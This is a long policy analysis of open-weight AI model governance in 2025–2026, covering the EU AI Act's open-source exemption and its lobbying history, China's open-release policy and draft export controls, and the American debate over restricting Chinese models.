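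An open licence does not exempt a developer from any of these obligations. In *Recital 104*, part of the Act's preamble, legislators reason that transparency is not a sufficient reason to exempt a model with systemic risk. This follows from the logic of the exemption, because public weights can replace a document describing a model's architecture but don't make the model less useful to someone planning a cyberattack. Another recital lists the way a developer releases a model, and the ease of removing its safeguards, among the factors that affect systemic risk, so openness can count against a model at this level.

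The European compute threshold is a tenth of the one California legislators chose for SB 1047 and later SB 53. Llama 3.1 405B, which SB 1047 would not have covered, used nearly four times the European threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, but until it does, larger training runs will push more of the best open models out of the exemption.

### What counts as an open licence

The Act does not define "open-source", and Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) pointed out that this left the European Commission some room for interpretation. The Commission interpreted the term in July 2025. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) require a licence to let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. If any of these rights is missing, the developer loses the exemption.

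The guidelines' examples of disqualifying terms include research-only licences, bans on redistribution, and extra conditions for companies with many users. Meta's Llama licence has a condition of the last kind, requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Some later Llama licences also deny people and companies based in the EU the rights to models that process images. Moonshot's requirement that large hosts of Kimi K3 negotiate a separate agreement also appears to be disqualifying. DeepSeek R1's permissive licence has no such condition.

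Developers who use the exemptions may ask for credit, require others to share modified versions on the same terms, and forbid uses that pose a significant danger to the public, if the restriction is proportionate. They may verify users' identities, but may not unfairly exclude people by country of origin. They may not make money from access, whether by charging for commercial use or by offering the model only on their own paid or advertising-funded site, but they may sell optional support. They do not have to publish training data or code, so an open-weight model can qualify without meeting Richard Stallman's standard for free software.

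The Commission also had to decide when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it, a problem that had troubled California's legislators. Modifiers generally take on a developer's duties once they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25, and the Commission acknowledged that few modifications reach it. It reasoned that the original developer can't foresee the effects of such heavy retraining. By implication, the developer should foresee the effects of lighter changes, including the cheap fine-tuning that removes safeguards.

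### The argument for European champions

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating text that imposed duties on "foundation models", the earlier name for general-purpose models, including open ones. Hugging Face, GitHub and several non-profits asked for lighter duties, mainly on behalf of researchers and small developers. By autumn, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states were moving towards tiered duties, with the strictest for the most powerful models.

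The talks broke down on 9 November. According to *AI Act at risk* (2023), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, Germany, France and Italy abruptly turned against regulating foundation models at a technical committee meeting, and the Parliament's representatives left two hours early. Later that month the three governments circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reported that the commitments would have bound only companies that signed up, with no sanctions at first.

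Mistral and Aleph Alpha had a direct interest in the outcome. Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, had released its first open-weight model in September. Fortune (2023) noted that Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, had backing from SAP and Bosch and the enthusiastic support of the German government, while Cédric O, a Mistral cofounder and former French digital minister close to President Macron, led Mistral's lobbying. Both companies feared being at a huge disadvantage to American and Chinese competitors.

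They argued, roughly, that OpenAI, Google and Meta already had more computing power, money, data and staff, and that equal rules would widen the gap because compliance costs weigh most on companies with few employees. If the European firms failed, Europe would have to buy its models from abroad and would have little influence over them, however well its law was written. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said that Europe had to regulate applications instead of technology if it wanted to compete at the top level.

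Commentators in Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, attributed the three governments' position to pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral. They called the position "regulation-washing", meaning lofty principles that nobody outside the companies would check. On 28 November, a group of AI experts warned the German government against dropping foundation models from the Act.

The proposal was also poorly suited to its own purpose. It would have freed GPT-4 from regulation along with Mistral's models, while leaving ChatGPT and other applications covered. American developers would have gained at least as much as European ones. Compliance work would have shifted to firms that build products on other companies' models, many of which are small and European.

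Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. It imposed binding duties on all general-purpose models, with heavier duties for those trained with more than 10^25 operations, and kept the exemption for open models. The three governments' codes remained only as "codes of practice", which a developer can follow to show that it is complying with the law. The deal included no national opt-out like the one the EU had allowed for genetically modified crops. Macron complained within days that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer invent, but France joined the other member states in approving the text in February 2024.

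The governments failed to prevent binding duties on foundation models, but they did better on the reach of the rules. The Commission said at the time that the threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and no European model. The governments' influence on the open-model exemption is less clear. They had opposed binding duties on all foundation models, open or closed, and legislators justified the exemption on grounds of research, growth and transparency, as the software groups had in the summer. Pressure from Paris and Berlin may well have helped to lighten the lower tier as a whole, but the public record does not separate its effect from that of the software groups.

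### Mistral's deal with Microsoft

On 26 February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest €15 million, provide computing power and offer Mistral's new flagship model, Mistral Large, on its cloud service. Mistral did not release the model's weights. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act, said that it had nearly collapsed for the sake of "European champions" and that European regulators had "been played".

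Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, answered that Mistral was independent and that Microsoft was one of its distribution channels. He said revenue from commercial models would pay for research and that Mistral would keep publishing open models. The previous November, he had argued that the Act should remain a law about product safety, with duties attached to uses. The small size of Microsoft's investment supports his claim of independence. Investors had valued Mistral at about €2 billion in December, so Microsoft's €15 million bought less than 1 percent, and Britain's competition authority decided in May that the deal gave Microsoft too little influence to investigate. In 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder.

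The partnership weakens the claim that what was good for Mistral was good for European independence, because a customer who bought Mistral Large through Microsoft still relied on an American cloud, and no one could download the model as a fallback. It does not show that Microsoft was behind the lobbying of 2023.

Mistral did not stay below the threshold for long either. Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large took slightly more than 10^25 operations. Its successor, Mistral Large 2, came out in July 2024 with public weights, but its licence barred commercial use, which disqualifies a model from the open-model exemptions under the Commission's later guidelines.

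Aleph Alpha's change of business bears on the economic half of the argument. By September 2024 the company had moved from competing in large general models to helping companies and governments use AI. The Act's duties on large general models did not begin until August 2025, so compliance costs can't explain the move, although the prospect of regulation might have discouraged some investors. The champions' supporters were right that money and computing power were short, but light regulation would not have supplied either.

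### Enforcement and the Omnibus

Developers had a year before the Commission could enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Its parent body, the AI Office, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

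The strongest of these powers, which lets the Commission order a developer to recall a model from the market, has the least effect on open weights because the developer cannot retrieve copies of weights it has published. A great deal therefore depends on how developers test open models before release, and on whether a small office can check that testing in time.

In July 2025 Mensch and the heads of several dozen other European companies called for a two-year pause on the Act's main duties. They got part of it through the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission presented as simplification. According to Gao Ya (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2028. The duties on general-purpose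 models kept their original timetable, and the Commission's Omnibus proposal did not change the open-model exemption.

In 2023 Germany, France and Italy asked the EU to regulate applications of AI and leave models to voluntary codes. By the end of 2026 the EU had done nearly the opposite. It was enforcing its rules on models and had postponed many of its rules on applications.

### Sovereignty as a budget line

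The exemption does not favour European developers. A Chinese model below the systemic-risk line qualifies if it has a permissive licence, while a research-only licence excludes a French model. The EU introduced preferences for European technology later, mainly through spending and public purchasing.

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission published a package of measures on technological sovereignty. The Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) defines the term as Europe's ability to "develop, control and scale" critical technologies while reducing its dependence on others. The Commission denies that this means protectionism. It presents open source as a way to escape lock-in to foreign vendors and commits to supporting open AI models with "appropriate safeguards". It names Mistral, which had failed to win an exemption from binding rules in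 2023, as a developer of open-weight models that offer a "sovereign alternative to closed-source systems".

The word here means control by European institutions and companies. It does not imply that individuals have privacy from their governments, which is central to Gladstein's case for open weights. The Commission had itself proposed in 2022 that online services scan private messages for child abuse material.

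Funding for open source is small. The Commission says the EU allocated €800 million to it under the current seven-year budget, and estimates that the new strategy needs €2 billion in public and private money over the next seven years. That is about €290 million a year for operating systems, office software and security tools as well as AI. The Commission says the EU spends roughly nine hundred times as much, €264 billion a year, on mostly American proprietary technology. The Commission's plans for hardware are much larger. It estimates that expanding data centres will cost around €200 billion, mostly private money, and plans "AI gigafactories", each with computing power equal to at least 75,000 advanced AI chips.

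Some public money goes to open models. *Beyond Open Source*, by Open Future, a European group that campaigns for digital commons, lists OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM among the projects with EU support. Open Future argues that source code is only one ingredient, and that open developers are falling behind proprietary ones in access to data. It wants legal confirmation that existing copyright exceptions for text and data mining cover AI. The AI Act does not help on this point, since its open-source exemption leaves the copyright duties in place.

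Procurement may matter more than grants. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services into four levels of sovereignty and require public bodies to decide which level each use needs. In some cases, buyers would also have to consider how much a bidder contributes to a European cloud and AI industry. In April 2026 the Commission used similar criteria to buy cloud services for itself, choosing four consortia made up mainly of European suppliers, according to *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). But the Act was still under negotiation in November. Its lowest level sets few conditions, so American companies could keep much of the market. The European Pirate Party objects that the Act's faster permits for data centres would also help those companies.

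Nine days after the Commission published the package, Anthropic cut off its two most powerful models under an American national security order that affected users in Europe. A Commission spokesperson called it a further example of why Europe must strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". She urged swift adoption of measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology and asked for cooperation with Washington on powerful models, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The order gave officials a much better example of the danger of that dependence than any they had cited in the package.

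It did not lead them to promise a European rival to the suspended models. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's adviser on industrial AI and the chair of Siemens's supervisory board, recommended that Europe spend less effort on competing with the United States and China at the frontier and more on using AI in industry. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed, telling the European Parliament that Europe needed its own computing power, especially for security, but did not have to build the most advanced technology to gain the most from it. She proposed tailored industrial models based on Europe's high-quality data. Companies that make such models often start from another developer's open weights, so the plan gives Europe a larger stake in whether American and Chinese developers keep publishing theirs.

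## China's policy of open release and its 2026 draft export controls

European governments and companies that plan to build on open weights depend partly on Beijing, which can stop Chinese laboratories from publishing their models. So far officials have let the major releases go ahead, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping publicly encouraged them. Three months later two Chinese ministries proposed adding the largest AI models to the country's list of export-controlled technologies, with quick approval for open releases. Chinese writers have defended both the releases and the controls on grounds of sovereignty, as ways for China to command technology that matters to it.

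### Why the state has encouraged open release

The laboratories moved first, for reasons of their own. In October 2022 the United States cut off exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models, and a month later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many Chinese laboratories, scrambling to catch up, began by building on Meta's open-weight Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Zhipu, a Beijing company known abroad as Z.ai, still kept its flagship model closed in 2024. It changed course after DeepSeek's R1 showed how much attention an open model could bring. Its product director, Li Zixuan, gave a second reason in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. A Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". (An API is a connection through which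 customers send queries to a model on the company's own servers.)

A shortage of chips also encourages open release. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power, which put it about two years behind. A laboratory with few chips has to choose between training its next model and answering its customers' queries. If it publishes the weights, other companies answer queries on their own machines, and outside developers improve the model at their own expense.

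Alibaba's behaviour fits this explanation. It runs a large cloud business, so it has the machines to serve users and a reason to attract them. In early 2026 it kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 behind its API, probably for business reasons, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). With Qwen 3.8 it resumed publishing the weights of its top model, but asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. Beijing has therefore never imposed open release uniformly on Chinese companies.

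The Chinese state does gain from open release, however. NVIDIA's hold on the chip market depends partly on CUDA, the software that most AI developers write for. Once a model's weights are public, engineers at Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can tune their own products to run it. Liang says that Chinese products are rapidly reducing CUDA's advantage, although it takes four Huawei chips to match one of NVIDIA's and the factories can't make enough of them.

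Alex Gladstein recommends open models to dissidents, but Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, doubts that the Communist Party is worried about letting people download them. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of Chinese citizens online must pass several identity checks on platforms that the state monitors, whichever model drafted the message. Developers also train the Party's political limits into the weights before release, and the strongest models need hardware that few private citizens own. A senior engineer at Zhipu made a similar argument to Cheung and Wang about foreign threats. Few actors have enough computing power to endanger China with its published models, the engineer said, and the one that clearly does, the United States, already has better models.

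### Weights as protection against being cut off

In official doctrine, development and security are parts of one goal. Xi said in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. Legal scholars have used this broad idea of security to argue that open weights protect the country.

Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei make the most developed version of this argument in a June 2026 article, summarised by Cheung and Wang. They argue that a Chinese ministry relying on a closed foreign model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the system, and can lose the service whenever the provider chooses. Switching to a closed Chinese model solves the first two problems, but the provider can still cut the ministry off. Only having the weights removes that risk. A government office, a bank or the military that has them can also run the model entirely offline and train it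 further on classified data. Gu Lingyun of Peking University, speaking at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty".

The reasoning is sound about possession, but a developer can give users possession of its weights without publishing them. It could supply them under contract to Chinese ministries and banks and to no one else, and those users would have all the protection that Zhang and Xu describe. Publishing to the whole world has to be justified by other benefits, such as help from outside developers and influence abroad. Gu also acknowledged the drawback that neither developers nor regulators can trace modified copies once they start to circulate.

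The scholars' sovereignty argument also came too late to have started the practice of open release. By June 2026 Chinese laboratories had been publishing strong models for years, for commercial reasons that Li Zixuan described openly. The argument may still help officials justify continuing the practice.

### Xi's speech and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Xi spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which alarmed US officials. "We must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing," he said. Some foreign observers took this as a decision to keep releasing weights regardless of the risk.

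Webster thinks they read too much into one line. The line came in the first of four "views" on AI, and in the second Xi called on countries to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". He ended the speech by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before anyone was publishing large language models. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes Xi's demand in the same speech for new laws, monitoring and emergency response systems. Xi endorsed both openness and control and left the balance between them to be settled later.

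At the same conference 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. The founders include Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa, Senegal, Russia and Pakistan, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) counts all of them as countries of the Global South. China says WAICO is meant to close the "intelligence gap" between rich and developing countries. Cheung and Wang compare it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development lender that Beijing set up a decade earlier. WAICO's members, however, could already download China's open models without the negotiation that each bank loan requires.

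Zhang Huibin expects countries that adopt China's models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them, which Zhang calls "using technology to carry rules". The rules include political ones, and Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, warns that the Party's information controls are embedded in Chinese models and spread with them. Open weights offer some remedy, because others can retrain the models. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. However, retraining works best on visible refusals, and a slant in ordinary answers is harder to find.

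### From the July talks to three tiers

Ten days before the speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The options included barring public release. Officials also raised the idea of treating the theft or leakage of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, likens the proposal to the controls the US Commerce Department placed on Anthropic's latest models in June because of their hacking abilities. Washington had lifted those controls by the time Reuters published.

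Scholars had been working on a more graduated scheme. At the May roundtable, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers of basic, general-purpose open models would only file a record with the regulator. Strategic and frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology bearing on national security would in principle stay closed, or be released only within a strictly controlled circle. Huang Li, another scholar, wanted a list of models that nobody may publish, such as those whose weights could help make components of chemical or biological weapons. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining tiered control to ordinary audiences.

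Webster expects officials to block open releases only when the remaining danger outweighs the economic and reputational gains, and thinks cyberattacks are a more likely trigger than dissent. American and British government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, though they rated leading Chinese models well below the top American ones at hacking. Because Chinese models are behind, American laboratories will probably be the first to encounter any new kind of disaster that powerful models cause, which may give Beijing time to hold back the next Chinese release.

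### What the October draft covers

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. The catalogue dates from 2001, and a 2020 revision added the kind of technology behind TikTok's recommendations, which gave Beijing a say over any sale of the app to an American buyer.

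The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. Exporters could not send prohibited technologies abroad and would need a licence for restricted ones. AI systems that generate and mutate malicious code would be prohibited, while AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities would be restricted.

Large models appear in both groups. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) sets out the thresholds in the draft's annex. A model counts as restricted if it meets any one of three tests:

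- its training took at least 10^26 operations, the same figure California uses in SB 53;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The last test is relative, so a model can leave the restricted group simply because rivals overtake it. The draft also restricts advanced agents, the design of chips at 14 nanometres or below, and the technology of clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips. It prohibits the export of models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service. Core data is the term in Chinese law for data related to national security, the main arteries of the economy and major public interests.

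MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. New open releases are not exempt, but they qualify for an "automatic licence". The ministry says exporters will essentially receive this licence as soon as they file, according to Xie and Huang's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). The table shows how the draft would treat each route by which a Chinese model can reach foreign users.

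| Route to foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |
| Restricted model through an API, app, website or online software service | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version of a restricted model on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| New open release of a restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Restricted model on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence, if the risk is relatively controllable |
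| Restricted model installed locally abroad in other cases | Ordinary licence |
| Model trained on core data and offered as a service | Ban |

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which exceeds the limit, but Moonshot published its weights in July and the draft would not affect them. To publish an equally large successor, Moonshot would need the Commerce Ministry's permission. The application may take very little time, but Chinese companies can currently release open models without asking. The European Union excludes the most powerful models from its open-model exemption, but it does not require developers to get a licence before publishing them.

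The draft is more lenient than Chen's proposal for the middle tier and similar for the top tier. Frontier models would need only a filing with nearly automatic approval instead of a full security assessment, at least as long as the ministry keeps open releases on its list of easy cases. The ministry has promised to adjust the catalogue as technology changes, mainly by removing outdated items, but that commitment doesn't prevent it from tightening the terms for open models.

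Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any listed technology. They must give the ministry the recipient's identity, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. The requirement covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and sales of the technology's owner to foreigners. On 23 October the AI company MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, so at least one laboratory thinks the rule covers open weights. Registration only creates a record and does not need the ministry's approval. Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December.

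### Sovereignty as a reason for control

The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson gave two reasons for listing AI technologies, according to iFeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). One was to keep AI "safe and controllable", a security argument about hackers and attacks on infrastructure. The other was to encourage open source and sharing.

Commentators in the state press also argued for national control. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese analysts say that China, once mainly an importer of technology, now also has core technologies of its own to keep from leaving the country. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, argues in the article that the catalogue protects the country's economic and technological interests and stops foreigners from "cherry-picking" its best work while they restrict what China can buy.

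Cui's argument and Zhang and Xu's both rest on the premise that China must control the technology it depends on. Zhang and Xu conclude that Chinese institutions need their own copies of model weights, while Cui concludes that the state must decide who else gets them. The two positions are compatible, since a government can ensure that its own banks hold copies of a model that foreigners cannot download. A Chinese official's appeal to sovereignty therefore gives foreigners no assurance that the next model will be open.

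### Countries that build on Chinese models

China offers developing countries the same kind of control. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* describes this as a promise of absolute control over their own digital infrastructure. American policy helped China make this case. After the American order against Anthropic's models in June, Saif Khan, a technology policy analyst, predicted at an event covered in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world would, "at least on the margin", prefer Chinese open weights to leading American models. Another speaker at the event feared a "Huawei model on steroids", in which countries come to rely on Chinese infrastructure that does not work with American systems.

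That reliance comes from what suppliers sell around the weights, not from the weights alone. Kimi K3 runs on servers with American chips, and a user can download it without a contract with a Chinese company. Sharma says suppliers give away the model and sell the surrounding cloud services, chips and support, and compares this strategy to Huawei's earlier expansion in telecoms. Malaysia's short-lived "sovereign AI" system of 2025 paired a DeepSeek model with Huawei chips. A government that bought such a package would control its model but have a long relationship with its chip supplier.

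India has treated Chinese models differently from Chinese services. It has banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps since 2020, yet in January 2025 its technology minister said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers to keep users' data in the country. DeepSeek's own service would not have given a rival state that protection. India also pays for the computing power that domestic companies such as Sarvam use to train models from scratch, which suggests that its government does not consider downloaded models sufficient. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, offers five explanations for China's releases and argues that several may be true at once. If so, planning is harder for India, because the releases could stop when any one of China's purposes changes.

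Singapore's national AI programme built a recent version of its Southeast Asian language model, SEA-LION, on Alibaba's Qwen, having used Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma for earlier versions. The programme's lasting assets are its regional-language data and the staff who know how to train on it, and it can apply both to whichever base model is best. Changing the base requires another round of training and testing, but this is still much cheaper than building a large model from scratch.

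In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS describes the draft as a sign of "a potential shift" in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. If Beijing did end open releases, models already downloaded would keep working, including the more than 100,000 that developers have derived from Qwen. Users would lose access to later versions, and that loss would grow quickly if open-weight models kept improving at their recent pace.

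Controls like those in the draft would affect countries differently. Singapore's Qwen-based model has about 32 billion parameters, less than a sixtieth of the draft's size limit, so new base models of that kind would probably stay free of controls. Governments and companies that want to run the strongest models on their own machines, especially for long unsupervised tasks, would lose out. The draft would still let them use those models through a Chinese company's API, but Zhang and Xu warned Chinese ministries against the same arrangement with a foreign supplier.

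WAICO members, including Malaysia as a founder, might get better terms. The ministry has promised "more convenience and support" for exports that members need for building capacity and sharing technology. But Beijing could withdraw such a concession in a later disagreement, whereas it cannot withdraw weights that a country has already downloaded.

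## The 2026 American dispute over restricting Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026, officials in Washington were discussing whether to keep Americans from using China's largest AI models, three months before Beijing proposed export controls on them. The options included sanctions on the developers, a trade blacklist and a ban on cloud companies doing business with them. Officials backed off within weeks, and in September a House subcommittee approved a bill to promote American open-weight models instead. In between, technology companies and officials argued in public about sovereignty, monopoly and theft. Those arguments probably did not cause the result, because officials had dropped similar plans a year earlier, largely out of public view.

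### The plans of 2025

During 2025 parts of the Trump administration worked on at least four measures against Chinese AI, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. It also circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open-source models. The White House considered an executive order allowing companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered issuing a warning about Chinese laboratories.

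Some of these measures would have made Chinese models risky to use without outlawing them. The hosting order might have come close to a ban in practice. No host can guarantee the behaviour of a model that somebody else trained, so a careful company would have stopped offering it.

Officials who wanted to keep regulation from slowing innovation blocked all four plans. Sriram Krishnan, an influential White House adviser on their side, later left the government, and by July 2026 Axios' sources thought the national security hawks were gaining influence.

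The US government was again considering blacklisting Chinese firms before Kimi K3 appeared. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

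### The June order against Anthropic

Washington's most drastic action against AI models that summer targeted an American company. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to bar foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from that model and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The government cited a security concern that it did not disclose at the time. Officials later described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Commerce restored Mythos 5 to some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Senator Schiff's office (2026) published an August letter to the administration in which five Democratic senators described these events.

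The order illustrated the self-reliance argument, since no agency could have switched off an open-weight model in the same way. Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 the next day and cited the order as evidence that nobody could rely on American models. Its shares rose 33 percent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. About 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order, saying it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Anthropic protested that other companies' models already had the capability in question.

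The senators argued that if Washington can cut off a leading American model without notice or published standards, companies and allied governments will protect themselves by adopting Chinese models. They asked for public rules and did not propose restricting open weights.

### Kimi K3 and the charge of theft

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. American companies were already turning to Chinese open models because they cost less, and K3 came close to the best American models. Three days later David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House from outside government, wrote on X that the leading closed laboratories were "already a duopoly" in revenue and that they wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

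Sacks saw OpenAI and Anthropic as the threat to Americans, and Chinese models as useful competition for them. Other conservatives took up the theme. In *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target*, published on the conservative site Townhall in September, Bolt (2026) argued that "Big AI" wanted federal regulation in order to limit open-source models, which would harm competition and innovation.

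Officials in the same administration talked about theft. On 21 July Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable and called the theft of American technology "unacceptable". The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government could sanction foreign developers "because of this theft".

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This takes far less computing power than teaching a model the same skills from scratch, so it especially helps companies short of chips. Anthropic had complained of distillation before Kimi K3 came out. In June it told a Senate committee that Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation campaign against it so far.

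Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, doubts the accusation against Moonshot because Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks when Kimi K3 launched. It was on sale for three days in June and then for about sixteen days between the end of the order and the launch. Moonshot could have collected useful answers in that time, but those answers could account for only the last stages of training so large a model.

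Masnick also rejects the word "theft". AI companies trained their own models on other people's writing, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. He regards distillation as another form of learning from published results. His comparison leaves out the terms of service that customers of closed models agree to, which forbid using the answers to train competitors. Breach of contract is therefore an easier charge to support than theft, though it gives a government much less reason to impose sanctions.

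The accusation of theft also does not depend on the weights being open. Anthropic would have had the same complaint if Moonshot had distilled Fable and kept the resulting model closed. The accusation could justify punishing Moonshot, but not restricting open-weight models from developers who had distilled nothing.

### What the proposed restrictions could reach

The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a later New York Times report on the internal debate. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spent weeks discussing how far to intervene. Five of the newspaper's sources said the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. Officials also discussed which models federal agencies could use.

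These measures would have affected different people, and each would have had gaps. The government published no draft, so the last column below is inferred from how open weights work and from the general design of each legal tool.

| Option | Who would have had to change course | What it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | American suppliers of the Chinese developer | Americans who download its weights |
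| Sanctions | Americans who pay the developer or sign contracts with it | Copies already in the United States |
| Ban on cloud companies' dealings with the developer | Hosts that need an agreement with it | Hosts of models with permissive licences, and people using their own machines |
| Limits on federal agencies | Agencies and some contractors | All other private use |

The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, yet in July 2026 the American company Hugging Face ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own systems. This suggests that the list would not effectively cut off American access, contrary to what Axios' sources thought.

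A ban on dealings would have affected Kimi K3, whose large hosts need Moonshot's agreement, more than permissively licensed models such as DeepSeek R1. If officials had gone further and forbidden American companies to host Chinese weights, they could have kept most Americans from using the largest models, which few people can run themselves, but they could have done little to stop someone running a 15-gigabyte Qwen model on a laptop. The burden would have fallen on companies that obey the law, while anyone planning a cyberattack could have downloaded the same file abroad.

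### The letter of 24 July

Twenty-five companies and organisations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July, and NVIDIA and Microsoft both put it online. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X and wrote that open models "enable sovereignty".

The signatories appeal to sovereignty three times. They write of "institutional sovereignty" and "American sovereignty and prosperity", and they ask policymakers to expand "sovereign use of AI across the economy". In the first and third phrases, the sovereign party is a business or other organisation that uses AI. They treat even "American sovereignty" as a result of organisations owning the value they create. By sovereignty, a European commissioner or a Chinese law professor would normally mean the power of a state, or at least control by its own institutions.

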